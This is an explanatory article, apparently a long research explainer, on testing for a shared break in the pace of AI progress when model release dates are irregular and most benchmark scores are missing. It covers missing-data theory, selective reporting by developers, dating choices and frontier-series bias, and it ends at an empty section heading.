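# Testing for a joint break in AI progress when release dates are irregular and most scores are missing

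## What do AI progress data look like, and what does a joint changepoint test do?

A changepoint is a date at which a measured quantity starts to behave differently and goes on doing so. Statisticians look for changepoints in records such as monthly unemployment figures, where readings arrive at fixed intervals and few are missing. Researchers measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They get new readings only when developers release models, which happens at irregular intervals, and most models have scores on only a few of the available benchmarks. A joint changepoint test checks whether several series of scores changed at one shared date, and a test for AI has to account for both the irregular dates and the missing scores.

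Interest in such a test comes partly from reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024 and write out long stretches of working before they answer. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on AI trends, found faster progress after their arrival on three of four measures. A newer worry is that AI systems may be speeding up AI research itself. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record and above the existing trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, raised the possibility of an acceleration but cautioned that the score is "just one data point". The Epoch Capabilities Index is a stitched index, which gives each model one capability number estimated from whichever benchmarks it has been tested on.

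A single benchmark seldom covers enough time to show whether the pace of AI progress has changed. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too close to full marks for further improvement to show. Hard benchmarks miss early progress because every early model scores zero on them. Long comparisons therefore need several benchmarks of different difficulty.

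### The score matrix

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compiles scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The data form a score matrix, a table with one row per benchmark and one column per model. Of its 6,802 cells, 1,324 (about 19%) hold a score, an average of about seven per model. Coverage was even lower before the paper excluded models with three or fewer scores.

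The mask is a table the same shape as the score matrix, with a 1 for each observed score and a 0 for each missing one. The gaps are far from random. The benchmarks in the collection date from 2016 to 2025, and developers seldom run a new model on a test that its predecessors had already mastered. Evaluators also prioritize frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so smaller models have more missing scores.

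Uneven release dates would make AI progress data difficult to analyze even if no scores were missing. The July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that GPT-4 led the capabilities index for roughly a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median duration of about seven weeks. Some models are even released together, as when OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on a single day in August 2025. Three scores from one day provide a good deal of information about the level of AI capability on that day but none about its rate of change.

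A recent break would show up in the newest models, but these have the fewest scores. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if it has at least four benchmark results. The newest benchmarks also contain few informative scores. Ho and colleagues found that most models still score near the bottom of them, so the fit probably overstates their difficulty. The time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation group METR, has a similar problem. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's task set contains few very long tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the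 capabilities they track as "getting harder to measure".

A recent break would be hard to detect even if no scores were missing, because little time has passed since it. If releases come at a steady rate, the standard error of a fitted slope is inversely proportional to the length of the data period raised to the power 3/2. A slope fitted to three months of scores after a break therefore has eight times the standard error of one fitted to a full year.

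### Level breaks, slope breaks and the joint test

A series is the set of scores on one benchmark or index, ordered by the release dates of the models. The simplest description of a series with one break is

score = a + b·t + d·1(t ≥ τ) + g·max(0, t − τ) + noise

where t is the release date and τ is the date of the break. The term 1(t ≥ τ) equals 0 before the break and 1 from then on. The number d is the level break, a sudden jump in the series. The number g is the slope break, a lasting change in its rate of growth. Raw percentages flatten out near 0 and 100, so analysts usually transform them before fitting straight lines; otherwise an ordinary approach to full marks would look like a slowdown.

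The two kinds of break are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two line segments that had to meet at the break, which amounts to setting d to zero, and found that growth rose from about 8 to about 15 index points a year in April 2024. If there was also a jump, it would distort the model's estimates of the slopes and the break date. Epoch AI's 2026 study let the jump and the change in slope vary separately, and found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

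A joint changepoint test extends the comparison to several series. The analyst picks a candidate date and fits each series twice, once as an unbroken trend and once with a break at that date. The improvement in fit is that series' evidence for a break there. The analyst adds the evidence across series, repeats the calculation for every other candidate date, and keeps the largest total. If that total exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, the test reports a break at the corresponding date. The series must share the break date, but each has its own starting level, slope and size of break.

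The false-alarm rate of such a test is the probability that it reports a break when none occurred, and its power is the probability that it detects a real break of a given size. Raising the threshold lowers both. Power matters most when interpreting a negative result. For example, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding benchmark and the fourth of its measures, but it had only about a year of scores there from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real break.

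### Why pooling helps, and when it does not

Suppose K series each have a break of the same size d at a known date, and each gives an estimate of d with standard error s. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel when the estimates are averaged. The average still centres on d, but its standard error falls to s/√K, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises from d/s to √K·d/s.

With d/s = 1.5 and a one-sided test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, the power is 44% for one series and 91% for four series tested together. None of the four would be convincing alone, and anyone with a handful of short benchmark records is in roughly the same position.

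Independence is a strong assumption here because the same models appear in many of the series, and a model that is unusually good or bad for its date tends to be so on most of its benchmarks. This shared deviation is called the release effect. If the errors in the four estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, power drops from 91% to 70%, even with a threshold that accounts for the correlation. With a threshold that assumes independence, the false alarm rate is about 12% instead of the intended 5%.

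Pooling also reduces power when the break is not widely shared. If only one of four series changes, the average contains a quarter of the signal, and power falls to 19%, compared with 44% from testing that series alone. If three of the four change, as in Epoch AI's results, power is 73%. A joint test is good for checking whether AI progress in general changed pace, but poor at finding a change confined to one area, such as coding.

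### A three-benchmark example

A small made-up example shows the difficulties together. Six models are released at months 0, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 18, and there are three benchmarks. In the mask below, 1 marks an observed score.

| | Month 0 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 9 | Month 10 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Benchmark B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
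| Benchmark C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Eleven of the 18 cells hold a score. This 61% coverage is three times that of the real matrix, but no release has all three scores, so the common practice of discarding incomplete cases would leave no data.

Irregular release dates can make a steady trend look as if it jumps. Suppose capability rises by exactly one point a month, with no break or noise, and six models are released at gaps of 2, 1, 6, 1 and 8 months. Capability then rises by 2, 1, 6, 1 and 8 points from one release to the next, so anyone who numbers the releases in order and ignores their dates will see sudden jumps.

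If a break occurred between months 3 and 9, Benchmark A would have three scores before it and only one after, which is too few to distinguish a jump from a faster slope. Benchmark C has no earlier scores, so it cannot show a change on its own. Benchmark B has two scores on each side, just enough to estimate the slopes before and after, but the estimates are imprecise. If the scores have a noise standard deviation of 2 points, and the pace doubles from one point a month to two, the estimated difference between B's slopes has a standard error of one point a month, as large as the true difference. A one-sided test at a 5% false-alarm rate would detect that doubling about one time in four, even if the analyst knew the noise level in advance.

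B also links the early and late periods without relying on the month 9 release, because the models released in months 0, 3, 10 and 18 all took it. A and C share only the month 9 release, so any direct conversion between their scales depends on that one model. If it scored 5 points too high on A by chance, aligning C with A at month 9 would raise all of C's scores by 5 points. The releases at months 10 and 18 would then appear to be above the old trend, and this apparent level break would be due entirely to the error in one score.

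Real benchmarks form chains of this kind. In a table that Epoch AI published for three mathematics benchmarks, no model has scores on both GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and FrontierMath, whose problems reach research level. OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, connects the two. Five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and all five score at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second. The link between these two benchmarks therefore rests on models near the ceiling of one and the floor of the other, where scores are poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones. Other benchmarks in the full index provide more links.

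### The analyst's decisions

Before running a test, an analyst has to choose which models to include in the series. One popular choice is a frontier series, which keeps only models that scored higher than every earlier release. In the analysis that located a break in April 2024, this rule cut Epoch AI's 149 models to 17.

Analysts must also choose a date for each score, because developers revise models after launch and keep the name. The table behind the April 2024 result lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 index points on 24 May 2024. Another table from Epoch AI lists the May version at 126.4 and a September version at 132.3. If the higher score belongs to the September version, a frontier point dated only weeks after the estimated break should move four months later.

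The analyst also has to decide how to handle missing scores. One option is to fill the gaps, for instance by carry-forward, which repeats the last observed value until a new one arrives. The others are to compress the matrix into a stitched index or to use only the observed scores. The analyst then chooses whether to test for jumps, changes of slope or both, and whether the break has to appear in every series. For its 2026 study, Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways and fitted eight kinds of curve to each version. Its main conclusions held across all four preparations. It ranked the curves by how well they predicted later scores, but its check on that ranking gives no false-alarm rate because it is, in Epoch AI's words, "an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test".

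A formal test needs a threshold, and textbook thresholds usually assume long series, independent errors and a break date chosen in advance. An analyst who searches many dates in a few short series that share models violates all three assumptions, so the actual false-alarm rate can be far from the stated one. Calibration means setting the threshold so that the two rates match, and it must account for every earlier choice about models, dates and gaps.

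## Why are scores missing, and when does the reason matter?

Missing scores always reduce the test's power because they leave less data. Some also raise the false-alarm rate because the remaining scores are not representative of the full set. Whether this happens depends on why the scores are missing. Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) set out the standard classification, which groups missing values by what their probability of being missing depends on.

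Scores are missing completely at random if the probability that a score is missing does not depend on any score, observed or not. An example is a network failure that wipes out a few evaluation runs. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) puts delays, exceeded rate limits and safety refusals in this category. Refusals are a doubtful case, since models refuse some questions far more than others.

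Missing at random is a weaker condition, despite the name. It allows the probability that a score is missing to depend on observed scores but, once those are known, not on the missing scores themselves. Suppose an evaluator runs a hard benchmark only on models that scored at least 60% on an easier one, and publishes every result. The scores on the easier benchmark then determine which scores on the hard one are missing.

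Scores are missing not at random if the probability that a score is missing depends on its value, even after accounting for everything observed. This happens, for example, when a developer leaves a disappointing benchmark result out of a launch announcement. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework* simulates an extreme version by deleting every failed answer to certain questions, so that only correct answers to those questions remain.

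### When the cause can be ignored

Let Y_obs be the observed scores, Y_mis the missing ones and M the mask. Let θ stand for the parameters of the score model, including any break, and ψ for the parameters that govern the gaps. The likelihood of the data in hand is

p(Y_obs, M | θ, ψ) = ∫ p(Y_obs, Y_mis | θ) · p(M | Y_obs, Y_mis, ψ) dY_mis

If scores are missing at random, the second factor does not depend on Y_mis and can move outside the integral:

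p(Y_obs, M | θ, ψ) = p(M | Y_obs, ψ) · p(Y_obs | θ)

Only the last factor contains θ. If the value of θ places no restriction on ψ, and vice versa, a maximum-likelihood fit gives the same trend and break whether or not the analyst models the gaps. Statisticians call such gaps ignorable.

This result holds for likelihood methods but not for simple averages. In the evaluator example, the average score on the hard benchmark overstates how well models in general would do, because weak models never took it. A joint model of both benchmarks can correct for this, but if the analyst drops the easier benchmark from the dataset, the gaps in the harder one are no longer ignorable.

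The result also applies to estimates, not to false-alarm rates. False-alarm rates are calculated over repeated samples, and Rubin's condition for ignoring gaps in such calculations is stricter, amounting to scores missing completely at random. An analyst who can leave the mask out of the likelihood may therefore still need it to set the threshold, so calibration has to simulate the mask.

No test on the observed scores alone can settle whether the other scores are missing at random, because the answer depends on the unseen values. In a changepoint test, selection can create a false break if its effect changes over time. If it inflates a series by the same amount throughout, it only raises the starting level and doesn't create a false break.

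### Benchmark turnover

The most visible cause of missing scores is that benchmarks appear, saturate and drop out of use. In the example below, capability grows steadily and every benchmark score rises by 2 points a month. Scores on the hard benchmark are always 60 points lower than scores on the easy one. Evaluators use the easy benchmark up to month 12 and the hard one from month 12 on.

| | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 20 |
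|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 50 | 58 | 66 | 74 | – | – |
| Hard benchmark | – | – | – | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Average of available scores | 50 | 58 | 66 | 44 | 22 | 30 |

The average rises by 8 points per release, falls by 22 points twice and then rises by 8 again. A changepoint test on the average would report a large downward break, although the trend in capability did not change. The gaps are ignorable because they depend only on the known release dates. A model that gives each benchmark its own starting level fits all seven scores exactly, with one slope and no break.

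Gradual turnover in benchmarks can produce a false acceleration. Suppose scores grow by 2 points a month, and evaluators track many benchmarks, replacing easy ones with hard ones at a steady rate over 30 months. If the replacement lowers the average by 60 points in total, or 2 points a month, it exactly cancels the growth. The average stays flat for 30 months, then rises by 2 points a month once the replacement ends.

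Separate starting levels are not always enough, because the same gain in capability can add more points on one benchmark than on another. If the hard benchmark rose by only 1 point a month, a model with one slope for both benchmarks would show a slowdown at the changeover. The joint test avoids this by giving each series its own slope.

Turnover on this scale is normal. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found scores for only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. They observe that developers often report scores for newer models on different benchmarks than for older ones. Evaluators usually retire a benchmark because its public scores are already high, so the resulting gaps are close to missing at random as long as those scores stay in the data.

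### Which models evaluators test

Whole models can be missing as well as single scores. Ho and colleagues concentrated on highly cited models when collecting data for their stitched index. A little over half of the models meet Epoch AI's criteria for being "notable", which include a training cost above $1 million, more than a million monthly users, or a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark. Under the last criterion, whether a model appears in the data depends directly on its scores.

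Analysts also affect which models are included when they discard those with few results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks and raised coverage to 23.3%. Minimums of 20 and 12 would have left 41 models and 69 benchmarks, with 47.8% coverage. The denser matrix is easier to analyze, but it describes only the models that attracted the most attention. If evaluators stopped testing small models one month, the average tested model would improve that month even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

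Removing models from a leaderboard can distort the scores of those that stay. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers. They found that the site had almost stopped showing users 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. They then simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the mix shifting from one to the other halfway through. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Withdrawing D at the halfway point changed the final ranking of all four models.

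The withdrawal in that simulation followed a fixed schedule, so it did not depend on the missing results. The ranking was wrong because the scoring method gives each model a single strength for all tasks. Ignorability guarantees little when the score model is wrong, and a stitched index with one number per model relies on a similar simplification.

### Selective reporting

Developers' choices about what to publish are the most likely source of gaps that are not ignorable. These choices affect much of the data, because about four in five of the scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos analyzed come from developers' own materials.

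Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test models privately and publish only the result they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's were all tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. The scores of the rejected variants are missing because they were lower.

To measure the advantage of keeping the best of several scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone can explain the 17 points a developer would have gained by keeping the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants added about 50 points, although the paper's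 summary gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but the result from the identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of the site.

Selection can also happen one benchmark at a time. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun said in an interview that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. The "Llama 4" column of the score matrix would then combine the best results of several models, and no single model would have that set of scores.

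These practices produce a false break if they start, stop or intensify at some date. Suppose scores scatter around a known trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, and developers publish every score until a certain date but only those above the trend afterwards. The later published scores average 2.4 points above the trend. With ten published scores on each side of the date, the estimated level break is about two standard errors in one series and more than four when four independent series are pooled. Pooling averages out random errors, but this error has the same sign in every series, so pooling strengthens the apparent evidence for a false break.

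One defence against selective reporting is to use only benchmarks that several developers report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) kept only benchmarks that appeared in at least two of five release reports from 2026, to exclude one-off picks. This limits a developer's freedom to choose a flattering benchmark, but the developer can still report a common benchmark for one model and omit it for the next.

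Independent evaluations fill some of the gaps, but a series that switched between them and developers' figures would show a level break at the switch, even if both were reported honestly. *GardenBench* (2026) cites outside testers who measured 65.2% for a Gemini model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where Google's paper had reported 71.8%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than 5 points.

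A model's first scores tend to come from its developer's launch announcement, while independent results arrive over the following weeks and months. The latest part of a series therefore probably contains the largest share of scores that developers chose to publish. If those scores are inflated, recent progress will always look slightly too fast, and the apparent break will move to later dates as time passes. An analyst can reduce the problem by treating all models alike, for example by using only scores published within a month of release.

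### When release dates depend on the scores

Developers also choose when to release a model, and they have reason to release one when it is unusually good. If they do, release dates carry information about scores. Singh and colleagues describe a sequence from November 2024 in which a Gemini model took first place on Chatbot Arena on 14 November, a new version of ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and another Gemini model regained it a day later. They argue that one developer could hardly lead twice within a week without testing several candidates at once. The sequence is consistent with developers timing releases by leaderboard results, but does not prove that they did.

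Geographers face a similar problem when officials place pollution monitors where they expect the air to be dirty, because the average reading then overstates pollution in the region. Diggle, Menezes and Su (2010), in *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling*, modelled this by letting the density of monitoring sites depend on the quantity being measured. The same model works with release dates in place of sites. Let S(t) be the distance of a developer's current unreleased candidate from the capability trend, with mean zero and variance σ², and let the release rate be

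λ(t) = exp(α + β·S(t))

When β is zero, the release dates carry no information about the scores. When β is positive, better candidates are more likely to be released. If S(t) is normally distributed, weighting its distribution by exp(β·S) moves the mean from 0 to βσ² and leaves the variance unchanged. Released models are therefore βσ² above the trend on average.

A constant β raises the whole series by a constant amount and creates no break. But if σ is 2 index points and β rises from 0.25 to 0.75 because developers become more selective, the average released model goes from 1 point above the trend to 3 points above it. This level break of 2 points equals about seven weeks of progress at the 15 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the period after April 2024. If competition instead pushed developers to release sooner and be less selective, the series would show a false slowdown.

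This kind of selection is hard for a joint test to handle because it acts through the release effect, which a model's benchmarks share. All the series therefore shift at the same date, as they would in a real break, and adding more benchmarks for the same models does not help.

Informative release dates can also help detect a break. Suppose a developer releases a model whenever it is exactly 5 points better than the last one. If progress doubles in speed, each release still adds 5 points, but releases come twice as often. The acceleration then shows up only in the dates, and a fit of scores against calendar time will recover it.

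### Two checks on the effect of gaps

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of selective reporting by comparing two groups of benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as reported if any of eight leading developers had published a score on it. To keep the groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left 9 reported and 10 unreported. They estimated each model's capability from each group and repeated the comparison using different benchmarks to fix the scale.

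Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress at the paper's average rate of 0.55 units a year, although the paper describes it as a sixth of a year. To see how often chance would produce such a difference, the paper split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each choice of scale. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the difference was not statistically significant.

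With only 19 benchmarks, this is weak evidence that the difference is zero. The comparison also does not cover the missing scores. If a developer published good results on a popular benchmark and withheld bad ones, only the reported group would be affected, and the check could not distinguish this from training aimed at the benchmark. The check also did not test whether the difference changed over time, which is what matters for detecting a break. If the whole difference of 0.12 units had appeared at one date, it would have looked like a sudden jump of more than two months' progress.

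The other check, from outside AI, tests whether a change in the mask alone causes false alarms. *Detection of Mean Changes in Partially Observed Functional Data* (Hudecová and Kirch, 2025) develops a changepoint test for sequences of curves with missing stretches. Its example is 19 years of butterfly counts at an English site, where each year is a curve and weeks of bad weather leave gaps. A year corresponds roughly to a model and a week to a benchmark. The test compares the observed values before and after each candidate date and sets its threshold by shuffling the order of the curves many times.

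Shuffling is strictly valid only if the pattern of gaps is stable, and climate change may have made gaps in the butterfly record more common. The paper therefore reports simulations in which the mean stays constant but the probability that a curve has a gap rises from 0.7 to 0.9 halfway through. Across sequences of 20, 50 and 80 curves and several versions of the test, the false-alarm rate stayed between 3.2% and 6.4%, close to the intended 5%.

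The result is reassuring only about small changes in the mask. The gaps were short, so the missing share of the data rose only from about 14% to 18%. In the AI score matrix, most cells are empty, and a benchmark can go from nearly full coverage to none within a year or two. The simulated curves also had no trend, whereas AI scores rise over time, and shuffling their order would remove that trend.

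In the simulation, whether a value was missing also didn't depend on how high or low it was. If low values had become more likely to be missing after the midpoint, the average of the remaining values would have risen, and with enough curves the test would have reported a break.

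## Which models and which dates should make up each series?

The analyst can use calendar time, release order or training compute as the time axis for each series. Calendar time suits the question of whether AI is improving faster per year. Release order counts models instead of days, so it leaves out any change in how often models are released.

Epoch AI's table of capabilities index scores up to August 2026 marks record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. The non-reasoning record rose 11.4 points in nine steps between March 2023 and February 2025. The reasoning record rose 25.8 points in 12 steps between September 2024 and June 2026. Reasoning models gained about 1.7 times as much per step but about 2.5 times as much per year, because the average gap between records also shrank from 80 days to 53. An analyst who numbered the releases in order instead of using their dates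 would miss much of this acceleration.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It is related to calendar time by

points per year = (points per tenfold increase in compute) × (tenfold increases per year)

A break in calendar time can come from either factor. If developers start increasing compute faster, only the second factor changes, and a plot of scores against compute stays straight. If they find better training methods, the first factor changes and that plot bends too. A compute axis therefore helps explain a break, but is hard to use for finding one because developers publish little about the compute used to train their newest models. The axis also leaves out the computation that reasoning models do while answering.

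### Dating a model

On a calendar axis, a model's date could be the end of its training, its release or its evaluation. The end of training is closest to the research that produced the model, but outsiders rarely know it. Release dates are public, although databases contain some odd ones. For example, Epoch AI's table dates the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to 25 January 2024. Evaluation dates are a poor guide to progress because evaluators often run new benchmarks on old models, so a 2023 model tested in 2025 would enter the series two years late.

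A constant delay between training and release moves a break to a later date without changing its size, but a changing delay can create a false break. Suppose capability grows by 15 points a year when dated by the end of training, and developers cut the delay before release from six months to three. If they do this all at once, the release-dated series jumps by 3.75 points. If they do it steadily over a year, they release 15 months of progress in 12 months, and its slope is 25% steeper until the change is complete.

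For a joint test, delays that differ between series are also a problem, because one break then appears at several dates. Take a series with no trend, a level break, and steady releases for T months on each side of it. If the analyst splits the series δ months away from the true date, the longer side mixes old and new scores, which shrinks the estimated jump to T/(T + δ) of its real size. The sides also become unequal in length, which raises the standard error. Together, these effects reduce the squared signal-to-noise ratio to a fraction

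(T − δ)/(T + δ)

of its value at the right date. With a year of data on each side, a three-month error leaves 60% of the evidence and a six-month error leaves a third. If three such series break at months 0, 3 and 6, the best shared date is month 3, where the joint test keeps 73% of the evidence it would have had if the dates had matched.

Epoch AI's earlier fits put the acceleration in April 2024 on its capabilities index and in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. Both series use release dates, so the six-month difference may come from imprecise estimates or from the different skills the series measure. If the delays between series are known, an analyst can shift each series before testing. Otherwise, the analyst can let each series break within a few months of the shared date, but the test is then more likely to find a break by chance, so it needs a higher threshold.

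### Pretraining loss as a series

In November 2026, OpenAI published a series of pretraining loss values that does not depend on public benchmarks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed this measure as a way to compare developers. It applies to base models, which have been through pretraining, the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. For each token (a word or part of a word), the evaluator takes the probability that the model gave to the correct token, then averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. This average is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A lower value means better prediction.

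OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models on one fixed set of its own code, so this row of the score matrix has no missing scores for those models and no change of benchmark. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two line segments to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

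The loss series still has a dating problem because its horizontal axis, as Raschka describes it, is "release or evaluation date". The record includes an internal model that OpenAI had not released, which can only have an evaluation date. Plotting it alongside released models makes the latest progress look too fast, because its eventual release date would be later. Cotra and Denain show the internal model on their chart but leave it out of the fit.

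The February break is also dated by model release, and the work behind it came earlier. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. If a model released in February took that long to train, its training must have started by November 2025, even if OpenAI released it as soon as training ended. The same comment offers a less dramatic explanation for the break, which is that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released a model around March 2026 that combined two years of research. If so, research could have advanced steadily while its results reached the loss series all at once. The commenter presents this as the hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim it is definitely true.

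A plot of loss against training compute, which Raschka says he would still like to see, would help test part of this explanation. The new models should lie on the old curve if OpenAI mainly caught up on scale, and below it if the improvement came mostly from better methods.

The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Loss per token equals loss per character multiplied by characters per token, so if the new tokens were 5% longer, an equally good model would have a 5% higher loss per token. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration afterwards. The post also notes that the set of test code is small,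 but its author doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact.

Loss measures a different part of progress from most benchmarks. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. This may be why Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the capabilities index accelerated over that period. The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own had a matching break, as Techkoll reports from METR. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, also seems to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies use different test data, but a joint test can include both curves because each series has its own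 level and slope.

### All models, flagships or records

Including every model gives the most data, but the result then depends heavily on which small models evaluators test. Epoch AI's table has about 230 models. Scores run from 54 to 126 for models released in 2023 and from 142 to 162 for those released in 2026. The top of the range rose by 36 points and the bottom by 88, mostly because the later part of the table contains no very weak models. The average of all models therefore rose much faster than the best score.

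A smaller set includes only named flagship releases. Epoch AI's version contains the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. This rule selects models by name instead of score, so a disappointing flagship can stay in the series. However, developers choose the names and may save a new number for a model that does well.

A frontier series can be built without judgment about model names, and it shows what the best available model can do. However, small errors in scores can change which models it includes. GPT-5 Pro entered Epoch AI's frontier series by beating GPT-5 by 0.29 points, although the 90% interval for its score is 3.6 points wide. Three of the 12 steps in the reasoning series are smaller than one point. GPT-5.1 scored 0.37 points below GPT-5, so it is not in the series.

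Extra versions of the same model can also raise the frontier. OpenAI's Pro version outscored the standard one by 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. In 2026, the Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 set records, but the standard versions released on the same days did not. Excluding Pro versions would make recent progress look slower.

Frontier series combine companies as well, and the companies may not have sped up together. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 break in the industry's frontier was really a break in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's table, so its trend and the industry's were nearly the same for much of this period.

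The table gives some support to the later Anthropic break. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from July 2023 to August 2025, then by about 21 points a year until June 2026. But without the last model, Claude Fable 5, the second rate is only about 16 points a year, measured to May 2026. Anthropic's best score also jumped by 7.5 points between October 2024 and February 2025, when the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI classes as a reasoning model. Anthropic may therefore have had a level break soon after OpenAI's and a slope break later. A test with one series per company could distinguish these possibilities, though each series would have fewer models.

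When a company has released few models, the choice of which model lines to include can also decide how much of a change looks like a jump and how much looks like faster growth. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the commenter dprkay used Claude to redraw a METR graph of Anthropic's models in several ways, including with only public models, with only the Opus line, and with trend lines that left out the Sonnet line. dprkay favoured a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, together with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump alone.

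### The bias of a maximum

A frontier series can rise faster simply because developers release more models. Suppose m models come out in a quarter, and their scores are independent and normally distributed around the trend with standard deviation σ. The expected best score is σ·e(m) above the trend, where

e(m) = ∫ z · m · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(m−1) dz

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The factor Φ(z)^(m−1) is the probability that the other m − 1 models all score below z. The integral gives these values:

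| Models per quarter | Expected best score above the trend |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ |
| 8 | 1.42σ |
| 16 | 1.77σ |

If releases rise from 4 to 16 per quarter, the best score rises by 0.74σ without any change in the trend. With σ = 2 index points, this is a false level break of about 1.5 points, or five weeks of progress at 15 points a year. If releases keep doubling, each doubling adds a similar amount, so the frontier rises faster. A false slope break appears when the growth in releases starts or stops.

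A frontier series can rise even when progress has stopped, because the record is the highest score among a growing number of models. With four new models a month and no trend, the expected record is 1.03σ above the mean after one month (4 models) and 1.77σ after four months (16 models).

Whether this counts as bias depends on the question. If σ reflects real differences between models, the best model available to users does improve when developers release more models. The frontier then describes the best available model correctly but overstates the change in the underlying trend. If σ reflects measurement error, the record score is partly luck, and the frontier is too high for either purpose.

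In Epoch AI's index, more frequent releases probably have only a small effect on the record over long periods. Eight models in the table set a record or came within five points of the current one in the first half of 2024, and 12 did in the first half of 2026. Going from 8 to 12 independent models raises the expected maximum by 0.21σ, or about 0.4 points if σ is 2. The record rose by more than 32 points between June 2024 and June 2026. More frequent releases therefore cannot explain most of the measured acceleration, but they could matter in a test for a small break over a few months.

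Because of the release effect, pooling frontier series does not average out the bias. An analyst can reduce it by drawing the same number of models at random from each period and using the best one in each sample. Subtracting σ·e(m) also works if the scores are roughly normal and σ is known. Both methods require data on the models that did not set records.

### Grouping by month or quarter

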